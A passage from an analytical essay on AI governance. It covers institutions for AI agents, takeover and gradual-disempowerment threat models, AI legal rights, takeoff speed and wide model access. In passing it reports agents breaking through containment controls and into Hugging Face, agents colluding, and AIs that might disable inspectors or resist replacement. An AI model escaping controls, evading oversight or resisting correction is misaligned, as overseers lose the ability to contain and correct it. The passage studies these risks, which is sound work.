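3. Different functions should be separate. One process would decide whether a finding is sound, and another how much attention it deserves.
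4. Judgements should come from independent sources, hence his precautions for choosing reviewers.
5. Criticism should lead to correction. A published paper would remain open to revision, and agents would earn rewards for checking old results.
6. People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and leave agents free to choose their methods.
7. The institution should change its rules when they have unexpected effects.

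Most of these remedies would suit a journal run by people, but Törnberg thinks designs that work for people may fail when AIs use them. Peer review has worked partly because papers take a long time to write, reviewers care about their reputations, and different reviewers make different mistakes. AI agents can produce huge numbers of papers, return under a new identity after behaving badly, and make the same mistakes as each other. Each remedy can also backfire. If agents must review papers to earn credits, they may write worthless reviews or trade favours. Open records that help people supervise agents may also help the agents coordinate.

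He therefore treats the principles as hypotheses. Researchers could give matched groups of agents the same tasks and resources under different rules, and measure separately how much each group achieves and whether it keeps to its purpose. He has set up a small journal, MoltJournal, as an example of an institution whose rules researchers can vary and observe. He adds that experiments can show whether agents pursue their goals, but not whether those goals are legitimate.

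The experiments give some support to both sides of Mijic's argument. A safety lead with real authority is an old human solution that also worked for teams of AIs. Voting is another, but its effects in Chen's game depended almost entirely on which model was voting. Nobody yet has a theory that predicts which human institutions will work for AIs, so Mijic's remedy of "good institutions" also requires research into which ones do.

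### From today's agents to superintelligence

In the market experiment, the firms could not bribe the program that fined them or seize the computer it ran on. That assumption is convenient for weak agents but dangerous for superintelligent ones, which might find it easier to disable the program than to obey the rules. The agents in the OpenAI incident already took a step towards this when they broke through controls that OpenAI had set up to contain them.

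The other results could improve or worsen as models become more capable. Many of the separate agents in *Worse Together* failed because they overlooked messages or never acted. Future models may stop making these mistakes, which would make a society of personal agents more workable. But agents that coordinate better on tasks like arranging a shared meal may also be better at conspiring.

None of the laboratory groups could gain anything permanent, either. A firm that escaped one fine still faced the inspector in the next round. A group of AIs that could take over a country might expect to escape inspection permanently, and researchers can offer that opportunity only in a staged test.

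For these reasons, failures in such experiments tell us more about superintelligence than successes do. When today's agents collude or neglect safety, they show that such failures require neither superhuman ability nor a long-held secret plan. A rule that restrains these agents has been tested only against agents of about that ability. A more demanding test would repeat the market experiment several times, making the firms cleverer relative to the inspector each time. If penalties stopped working when the firms were only slightly ahead, people would have a warning well before superintelligence arrived. If penalties kept working across a wide gap, Mijic's case would be much stronger, although the largest gap would remain untested.

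## Would a society of AIs keep a place for humans?

Rules that stop AIs from robbing one another might not protect people. Ancient Athens had courts and contracts, but it also had thousands of slaves. Mijic hopes that people would keep their property, but that depends on how hard it would be for AIs to abandon today's rules.

### Inheriting human property rules

An AI that joins the existing economy has to use that economy's bank accounts, contracts and courts, because everyone it trades with uses them. An AI that switched alone to rules that exclude humans would lose its trading partners, so a great many AIs would have to switch at about the same time. Mijic concludes that the switch becomes harder the further AI has spread under the present rules. He also expects AI property systems to admit as many members as possible to grow, as Bitcoin does.

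Critics in the thread under MIRI's essay pointed to animals, which have no property because they cannot resist and their land is worth more to people than their cooperation. Mijic replied that the law protects the property of many pensioners and disabled people who cannot work or fight either. Others said it does so because workers expect to grow old themselves, and because people who cannot work often have relatives who care about them. Families objected, for example, when the Nazis murdered disabled people. AIs would not expect to become human and would have no human relatives.

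Slavery is a harder case for Mijic. One commenter argued that general theft is bad for nearly everyone, but that rules allowing one group to rob another can last if the robbing group is stronger and everyone can tell who belongs to it. American slavery survived for generations alongside strong property law, and humans and AIs would be at least as easy to tell apart. Mijic answered that alliances rarely follow such divisions. Germans fought the English, who were barely different from them, and both sides looked for allies much further away. But European powers also fought one another throughout the centuries of the slave trade, and their rivalry did little to help the people they enslaved.

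Humans could also lose out under rules that still included them. A critic gave the example of the English enclosures, in which landowners fenced off land that villagers had shared, and many villagers became landless labourers. Someone objected that enclosure helped produce more food and that living standards later rose for every class. The critic answered that this was little comfort to the villagers, and that next time the winners might be a trillion AIs and a handful of humans.

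### Horses, wages and scarce computing

Most people own little apart from their ability to work, so property rules will protect their living only if somebody wants that work. MIRI expects superintelligence to have no use for it, and compares humans with horses. Once people had cars, they replaced their horses and turned the surplus animals into glue rather than continuing to trade with them.

The usual objection appeals to comparative advantage, a principle associated with the economist David Ricardo. Someone who is worse at everything can still gain from trade by doing whatever they are least bad at, which frees the better party for more valuable work. MIRI replies that this fails when the stronger party would gain more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading with it. Even without violence, the principle implies only that some trade is worthwhile, not that the weaker party will earn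 enough to live on.

Suppose that one computer chip can do 100 days of a bookkeeper's work every day, and that it costs $5 a day to rent. An AI then does a day's human task for five cents of computing, and nobody will pay a person more than five cents for it, unless they particularly want a human. If *r* is the daily rent of the chip and *n* is the number of days of human work it does in a day, then

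*highest daily wage = r/n*

Suppose instead that chips are scarce and a drug company will pay $20,000 a day to use this one for research. Anyone who wants it for bookkeeping has to match that offer, so a day's worth of AI bookkeeping costs $200, and a human can charge up to $200 for the same work. The AI is still as good at bookkeeping as before, but the chip it runs on is worth more in drug research.

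| Daily rent of the chip | Days of human work it does in a day | Highest daily wage |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100 | $0.05 |
| $20,000 | 100 | $200 |
| $20,000 | 10,000 | $2 |

In the last row, better software makes the chip a hundred times as productive at bookkeeping while its rent stays the same. Wages will fall unless the rent rises as fast as the AI improves at the jobs people do. But a high rent attracts competition. If manufacturers can make and run another chip for $5 a day, they will keep building until the rent falls towards $5, unless a law or a shortage of energy or factories prevents them.

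Scarce computing would in any case help its owners much more than workers. In the second row, the bookkeeper earns at most $200 a day, while the chip's owner earns $20,000. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) reaches a similar result with a general model in which production needs both machines, including chips and robots, and instructions, which can come from people or AI. While AI is only a tool, people keep a large share of income because the instructions still depend on them. Once AI can do every essential task alone, human instructions become replaceable. Machines are then the slowest-growing input that production needs, and their owners' share of income gradually approaches 100%.

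Some human work might keep its value for longer. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that when AI agents do most of the work, the scarce resource will be people who can check the results and accept liability for them. But it also predicts that the range of work agents can do will grow faster than people's capacity to check it. Human checkers would then keep their jobs only where customers or the law required them.

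*The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds that labour-market projections so far suggest work will shift between jobs rather than simply disappear, with people doing more supervision and judgement. Growiec and colleagues would expect this while AI still needs people for many tasks, so the projections are little evidence of what would happen once AI no longer needed people.

### Losing influence without a takeover

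People who lost their jobs to AI would lose leverage as well as wages. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people to function, so they cannot neglect people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has existed in every society so far. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will gradually remove it, and that deliberate steering will then weaken too.

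Wages give workers buying power. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, so firms mostly make what people want. If AI takes over the work, workers will receive a smaller share of the money, and firms will have less reason to serve them. Firms have good reasons to replace workers with AI, because they can copy a trained AI in moments, run it day and night, and avoid many of the taxes and rules that apply to employees. People who expect AI to take over an occupation will stop training for it, which will speed up the replacement.

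Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and most of the economy serves the purposes of AI systems. In the more severe one, AI firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing. Entertainment might still be almost free, since it needs little except computing.

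In culture, ideas have depended on people to survive. Kulveit and colleagues compare ideas to organisms that live on human hosts. Some ideas help their hosts, as recipes and crafts do, and others harm them, but an ideology that destroys its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems can write, recommend and pass on ideas without human hosts, so this limit on harmful ideas would weaken. Culture might also change too fast for people to learn which new forms of persuasion to distrust.

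One early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories about it entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could make unrelated models imitate it. The case did little harm, but it shows how a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. People could still have a lively culture of their own in a world where many patterns spread this way. Kulveit and colleagues compare their position to that of Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and wider audiences but little influence over the states around them.

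States have depended on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that needs skilled workers has reason to pay for schools, and one that needs soldiers has reason not to mistreat their families. Officials and police can also refuse orders. AI could supply the revenue and do the work these people do, and could help a government predict protests and stop them early. Laws that AI drafts and interprets might become too complicated for citizens to challenge. People might keep the vote while elected politicians understood and controlled less and less of what the state did. These changes would also make it easier for someone to seize power deliberately.

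Harm can spread between the economy, the state and culture, so we can't rely on a healthy state to repair the economy, or a healthy culture to repair the state. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes for decades. AI companies that profit from replacing people could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that make replacing people easier.

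### How competition can drive people out

Gradual disempowerment fits Mijic's picture of a world shaped by many agents. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. But the paper gives no reason to think that more agents would reduce the risk, and competition among many holders of AI can make it worse.

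Suppose ten firms each sell a product for $100. Each spends $95 making it, including $8 on staff who check and can veto the decisions of the firm's AI. If one firm dismisses those staff, its cost falls to $87, so it can charge $94 and earn $7 a sale instead of $5. The others would lose $1 a sale at that price, so they must dismiss the staff who check their AI or lose customers. All ten might have preferred a market in which everyone kept human vetoes, but giving more firms access to the same AI would make an agreement to keep them harder to reach.

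Countries face the same pressure. Those that keep people in charge of their economies and armies may fall behind those that do not, and the strongest economies could end up in the countries whose citizens have the least say. Limits on AI therefore depend on agreement between countries, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and governments to be more tempted to evade these limits the more profit they give up by following them.

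Even a government without rivals might replace its officials with AI, because AI would obey it more reliably. Competition also protects customers, as Mijic argues, but only while they have money to spend, and they would lose that money through gradual disempowerment.

### Living on capital instead of wages

People who can no longer sell their work could still live on what they own. If AI raised world output a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything the world produces today. People could live very comfortably on that, provided land and energy did not become too expensive.

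Most people own too little for this to happen without a change in policy. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. They think the policies most likely to reduce inequality are giving everyone a stake in capital such as computing and robots, or taxing that capital to pay everyone a basic income. These policies would do far less if autonomous AIs owned the capital and kept the income. In the model, AI-owned capital has the same effect on a country's citizens as foreign-owned capital.

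Redistribution would protect people's incomes better than their influence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that it makes citizens depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Some governments that live on oil money instead of taxes already have less reason to listen to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI by the tokens, or pieces of text, that it processes, also draws the comparison with oil-funded governments and concludes that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive. Norway supports this emphasis on timing, since it was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

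Owning capital may not preserve human influence for long either. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost influence to entrepreneurs. Human shareholders could lose influence in the same way if the firms they owned grew more slowly than AI-run firms.

AI delegates might help people keep up with other AIs. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing delegates that could represent a person's interests faithfully and deal with other AIs at their speed, much like Mijic's "Guardian Angels". This is one of the better arguments for wide access, because a delegate that answered to a rival or to the state would be of little use. But even an excellent delegate could do little for someone who had nothing to offer and no rights to enforce, so delegates would have to secure people's rights and property while people still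 had bargaining power.

### How much power would people lose?

AI could gain a great deal of power without people losing any. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes power over others from the power to do things in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. If one party gains illegitimate power over another, the other necessarily loses power. But a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and can do more with it, while patients gain the power to live longer. The standard argument that AIs will seek power concerns the power to do things, so it does not directly imply that humans will lose power.

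People might still lose their place. AIs could control what people do, which Bales calls domination. They could leave people unable to build good lives, which he calls incapacitation, or take away humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement. These losses can occur separately. For example, humans would be disenfranchised on the largest scale but not incapacitated if they kept most of the Earth's resources and lived well while AIs settled the rest of the galaxy. AIs might allow this because they cared slightly about people, or because people had weapons destructive enough to deter an attack.

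Bales also finds that AIs have a strong reason to control people only within a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, where they are capable enough to do so but still want human labour or fear human resistance. More capable AIs might have no reason to control people, but could still take the resources people need, especially if their goals had no limit in time or scale. Bales considers the arguments for such extreme goals and abilities speculative, and does not think they show that radical disempowerment is likely.

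This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme predictions about takeover, but a weaker reason to doubt gradual disempowerment. Bales notes that many AIs with modest goals could together deprive people of resources, and he leaves that case for others to analyse.

It is also uncertain whether the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The paper points out that depending on AI need not lead to this. A country might rely on AI to run its farms and hospitals and still be able to change who controls the AI or what it is used for.

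People might also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, such as that of Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback that worsens a society's slide towards disaster but leaving out the social movements and conflicts that might slow or reverse it. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of very advanced AI could itself cause upheaval before the AI arrives, which makes a smooth decline less plausible. Whether resistance would succeed depends on when it came, because a strike can't hurt an employer who has already replaced the workers.

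### Legal rights for AIs

The law could also give AIs something to lose from conflict with humans. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, start from the fact that an AI is legally its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI then has reason to resist, which gives people reason to respond more forcefully. Threatening the AI with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects people to switch it off.

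They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to a war. An example with invented payoffs shows how trade might change it:

| What one side does | Its payoff if the other side keeps the peace | Its payoff if the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Attacks | 5 | 1 |
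| Keeps the peace, with trade | 7 | 0 |

Without trade, attacking is better in both columns. If peaceful trade adds 4, a side that expects peace does better by staying peaceful, which yields 7, than by attacking, which yields 5. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

To make such trade possible, Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. People might give an AI computing power in exchange for a cancer cure. A mutual promise not to destroy each other would be unenforceable as a contract, because the side that was destroyed could not sue. Many small contracts are easier to enforce, and together they give both sides something to lose. They argue that a right not to be switched off would work less well, because it helps AIs only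 by making people worse off, and people cannot credibly promise to keep honouring it.

This argument depends on humans having something to sell. In the example, trade must be worth more than 2 to the AI, and human work that costs five cents to replace adds almost nothing to that value. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may stay better than AI at some valuable activities, and may keep a comparative advantage even after AI overtakes them because AI labour becomes so valuable. This reply depends on computing power staying scarce. People could also sell computing power they own, but an AI strong enough to seize it might not need to buy it.

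Having many AIs could weaken the incentive further. Bales cites research finding that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, while trade with many others can make it more likely, because each country depends less on any one partner. He suggests trade might therefore keep the peace best in a world with only one advanced AI. If AI were widely dispersed, each AI could more easily replace its human customers with other AIs.

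Letting AIs own property would also conflict with the measures against gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues propose, which include restricting AIs' ownership of assets. *How to Count AIs* (2026) faces the same problem with its proposal for "A-corps", legally recognised companies that AIs would run on behalf of human owners. It replies that the profits from automation would otherwise probably go to the few companies that develop and own the technology. That is a fair point about inequality, but it does not show that most people would own a share in an A-corp. Salib and Goldstein do not regard private rights as a complete solution, and expect the law to impose duties on AIs too. Those duties could include paying taxes to support people, as long as someone could still make the AIs pay.

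## Will one AI project pull far ahead of the others?

Duties, fines and contracts bind an AI only while someone is strong enough to enforce them. In Mijic's scheme, rivals of roughly equal strength do the enforcing. The cat food company's coup fails because the police have AI about as good as the company's. Mijic's side conceded in the thread under MIRI's essay that this balance depends on how AI takeoff happens. A single AI might keep improving itself and pull ahead, or companies might sell most of their innovations to everyone else.

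### Speed and the number of leaders

Several projects could go through a fast takeoff at almost the same time, so it need not produce a single leader. A slow takeoff could still leave one project far ahead, for example if its rivals ran out of money or a government merged its country's projects. But any lead matters more when progress is fast, because a rival four months behind is then much further behind in capability.

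People also disagree about speed because they time different things. MIRI's example is AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go in a single three-day training run, though the field as a whole took years. A participant in the thread pointed out that Go programs had reached the level of strong amateurs by 2011. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and the world-class player Lee Sedol, who still won one game out of five, in March 2016. In chess, computers took about forty years to go from a human level to far beyond it. Another participant cited research by AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, and concluded that AI typically crosses the human range within ten years, and often within a few.

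One of MIRI's critics in the thread thought that three years of roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely, because people could use that AI to study misalignment and guard against its successors. A defender of MIRI replied that nobody could say with much confidence what those years would be like.

### How AI could speed up its own development

The main reason to expect a fast takeoff is that AI can do AI research. Better chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can start using a better model to build the next one almost immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) argues that this loop could compress years of progress into months. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

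Leading AI companies employ only thousands of human researchers, but they could eventually run millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens of text a day. A model generates about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person one day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. This estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's models.

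A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Economists describe this with *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency here means how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. When *r* is 1.2, the next doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78, times as much research as the last. Twice the workforce finishes that in 0.89 times as long, so progress speeds up. When *r* is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much research, which keeps twice the workforce busy for 1.35 times as long, and progress slows down. In general,

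*time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)*

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, and small differences in *r* have large effects. The table shows these effects for a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the recent pace of software progress in AI training.

| *r* | Source of the value | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
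|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Illustration | 1.35 times as long | 20 years |
| 0.83 | Estimate from computer chess | 1.15 times as long | 7.7 years |
| 1.07 | Estimate from recent AI models | 0.96 times as long | 3.1 years |
| 1.2 | Estimate from computer vision | 0.89 times as long | 2.4 years |
| 1.89 | Estimate from language models | 0.72 times as long | 1.3 years |

Chan and colleagues use estimates from three fields of AI research, with central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. In their version, research output also grows faster than the workforce, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

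Nobody knows *r* well enough to rely on these dates. The plausible range for each of the three fields is wide, and for two of them it extends below 1. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from more chips. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training. *r* also cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually reach physical limits.

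### More workers or better ones

The calculation treats many mediocre researchers as equivalent to one excellent one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that no number of first-year computing students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

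The range of tasks AI can do and its efficiency both have to improve quickly. If a project has ten steps of a day each and AI does nine of them instantly, the project still takes a day, and greater efficiency alone can't shorten it. But if AI learns the tenth step without becoming more efficient, the same computers can run no more AI workers than before, and those workers have to cover more tasks.

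Tadepalli measures AI capability by how long a task would take a person, using the length at which AI succeeds half the time. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He combines this measure with data on how long research tasks take, and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Progress at this rate would probably be fast enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

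The evidence on efficiency is much more evenly balanced. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading AI laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold. This gives an *r* of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew all the uncertain numbers at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws produced a self-sustaining acceleration, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The share was zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

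### Computers, data and time

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. An AI workforce could produce thousands of promising ideas a day and still have to wait for computer time to test them. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that how much this shortage slows research depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. If it replaces them poorly, a fixed stock of computers caps useful research, however many AI researchers there are.

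The evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion from software improvements alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. It might be possible if researchers can test ideas on small models and predict how well they will work on large ones. Researchers can already do this for some ideas, but others work well only at large scale.

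Training runs can take three months or more, which limits how quickly one generation of models can follow another, although developers can keep improving a model after its main training. The supply of text on the internet will also probably grow too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028. Models can still learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. AI research has some of the same advantage, but biology often requires slow experiments on living things. A project could therefore pull far ahead in software or hacking while staying much closer to its rivals in medicine.

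These limits also affect which project would lead. If ideas are the scarce resource, a small laboratory with better software might overtake all the others, but if experiments are scarce, whoever owns the most computers has the advantage.

### What is already happening inside the laboratories

AI now does a substantial part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research. Its researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so the 46% figure doesn't measure how much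 of all research AI can do.

The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with only broad direction from people rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues.

It is harder to show that this has made AI itself improve faster. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, examined Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further.

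A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic's Mythos model was a one-off jump. In May, Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training computing might explain its abilities. METR, which had later models to examine, including unreleased ones, rejected the idea that Mythos was only a one-off jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted well. Even on that reading, progress has sped up, though by less. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because METR could publish very little of the underlying data.

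Faster progress across the field would not by itself create a single leader. If every laboratory has similar agents, all of them may speed up together. But the agents are expensive: Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth a day, which few universities or small companies could afford.

### How far apart are the leaders now?

At present, several developers are fairly close to the lead. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI ability. In May 2026, the best public models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta were within about four points of one another on this index, less than the margin of error on most individual scores. The best models from three Chinese developers, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, were about eight to nine points below the top. Epoch AI equates eight points with roughly four months of progress, so at least seven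 developers in two countries were within about five months of the best public model.

Open-weight models show how quickly abilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. Estimates of their lag depend on what is tested:

| Comparison with the best closed models | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index, earlier estimate | 3 months |
| Epoch AI's general index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
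| Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Hacking and cyber defence, UK government institute, August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking and cyber defence, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Private tests | 8–10 months |

The figures for public and private tests come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 tests. The longer lag on private tests is probably more accurate, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The British figure comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the October figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The two groups of researchers measured hacking ability separately and got similar results.

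A model that is only months behind can still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June the best open model scored 51 on another index, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is for a score of 51, and it does not show how long open models will take to reach 60.

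Falling costs help followers in the same limited way. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, the price halves in about four months. So a hospital or a small country can soon afford abilities that only the richest companies had until recently. But the leader's costs fall too, and the leader can spend the savings on running more AI researchers.

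All these comparisons leave out models that nobody outside a company can test. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident, for instance, ran on such a model. A company that used its best model only for its own research could get much further ahead than the public rankings show.

### Hanson on lumpy progress

Robin Hanson has long argued that one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* he expects AI to develop much as energy and transport did, with many competing suppliers whose products have similar abilities and improve gradually. He expects competition to limit harm, as it does when armies face other armies and employees can leave a bad employer. If the AI that scheduled a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it.

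Hanson thinks Yudkowsky's fears require unusually "lumpy" progress, in which a few huge breakthroughs account for most of the gains. The first team to find one could jump far ahead of the others. Innovation is often lumpy in a narrow area, but Hanson argues that the lumps average out over a broad one. A new kind of battery may transform electric scooters while barely changing the overall trend in transport. "Mental tasks" is an even broader category than transport, so a breakthrough that transformed all of them at once would have to be larger than any in the history of technology.

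Recent progress has contained at least one sizeable lump. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. The breakthrough did not give OpenAI, its inventor, a lasting lead. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight one, R1, in January 2025, at about the time when the gap between open and closed models was smallest. Rivals copied this lump within months, which fits Hanson's picture quite well.

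But the feedback loop can produce a decisive lead without any lumps, so Hanson's argument does not cover it. Suppose two projects follow the same smooth path, four months apart. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 1.9 times as efficient as the follower's, and a follower with twice as many computers could make up the difference. Then suppose progress accelerates as Chan and colleagues calculate. By the time progress is ten times as fast, the leader's software has doubled in efficiency just over four times in the last four months, making it about 18 times as efficient as the follower's. The follower is still only four months behind, but hardly any rival would have enough computers to compensate.

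The same arithmetic supports Hanson if *r* is below 1. At an *r* of 0.7, a four-month lead makes the leader's software only about 1.2 times as efficient as its rivals' after five doublings, and the projects become more equal over time.

Chan and colleagues fear that a country could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one in this way, especially in cyberspace, and that rivals might attack first to prevent it. But to turn more efficient software into military or economic power, the leader would still have to build weapons or factories, and experiments and supply chains take time however clever their designers are. If that takes a year and the follower is four months behind, the follower may well have similar software before the leader can use its advantage. A short lead is most dangerous in cyberspace because hacking needs no factories.

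The example also assumes that the follower stays exactly four months behind. Followers have usually caught up by hiring the leader's staff, reading its papers and studying its products. If companies sell their innovations, as Mijic expects, a rival could also rent the leader's best model and use it for its own research. But a company whose AI does most of its research has fewer employees for rivals to hire, and it may earn more by using its best model than by selling it. Followers could therefore find it harder to catch up just as the feedback loop becomes strong.

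Today's evidence favours Mijic and Hanson, since several developers are nearly level and others copy their methods within months. But almost all of that evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, and the argument for a runaway leader is about what happens once AI does most of it.

### Signs of a widening gap

Some measurements would show fairly early which way things are going:

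| What to measure | Sign that the gap is widening | Sign that it is closing |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of followers on private tests | It grows, or stays the same in months while progress accelerates | It shrinks while progress is steady |
| Time to double software efficiency with the same computers | It keeps getting shorter at one developer | It gets longer everywhere |
| Delay between internal use of a model and its release | Companies keep their best models to themselves for longer | Companies release them almost at once |
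| Size of experiments needed to test a new idea | One laboratory can rely on small, cheap tests | Everyone needs large experiments, and several rivals have the computers to run them |
| Number of developers close to the best model | It falls | It rises |

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the exact pace of efficiency gains in the most advanced models would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs, more than all the other inputs to his model combined. Existing estimates of that pace differ by a factor of ten.

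Outsiders can measure how far public models lag behind the leading one, but only the companies know how quickly their internal software is improving or how long they have been using an unreleased model. Chan and colleagues say existing reporting laws either don't properly cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify which figures to report. They want governments to require standard figures, including how much of the research AI does and how each company divides its computing power between experiments and the AI systems that do research. Without these figures, governments and rivals might not learn that a company had a decisive lead until it chose to use it.

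## Does giving everyone powerful AI make the world safer?

A company's secret lead would matter less if everybody could use the best models as soon as they existed. Supporters of wide access think it would protect the public from AI companies and from most other dangers. Opponents worry about what the least scrupulous people would do with the same models.

### The case for wide access

Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, made an early version of the case for wide access in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models. He compared such models to computers and pens, which nobody can guarantee to be harmless. A regulator who insists on a guarantee has to limit the public to a narrow service, such as a chatbot that refuses certain requests, while the company's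 staff keep access to the full model.

Howard thought this gap would become intolerable if AI became very powerful. People with the full model could shape what everyone else believed and use it to build even better models. Those who most want power would also seek access to it. They could take jobs at the company, bribe its employees or steal the parameters, which are only numbers and so are easy to copy. Howard therefore expected the restrictions to leave the best AI with the rich and the unscrupulous.

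He preferred to ask what would happen if everyone had the full power of AI, much as Enlightenment thinkers had asked about education and the vote. He wrote that "most people are not Bad Guys" and expected them to use AI mainly to create and protect. Experts on computer security or biological weapons could use the best models to study threats and share their findings, as programmers do with open-source software. The law would punish harmful uses without restricting the models.

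Later events have weakened two of Howard's claims. Training a leading model cost about $100 million in 2023, which he thought most governments and any large company could afford, but it now costs billions. He also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model cannot do harm until somebody uses it. But in July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face during their developer's own tests.

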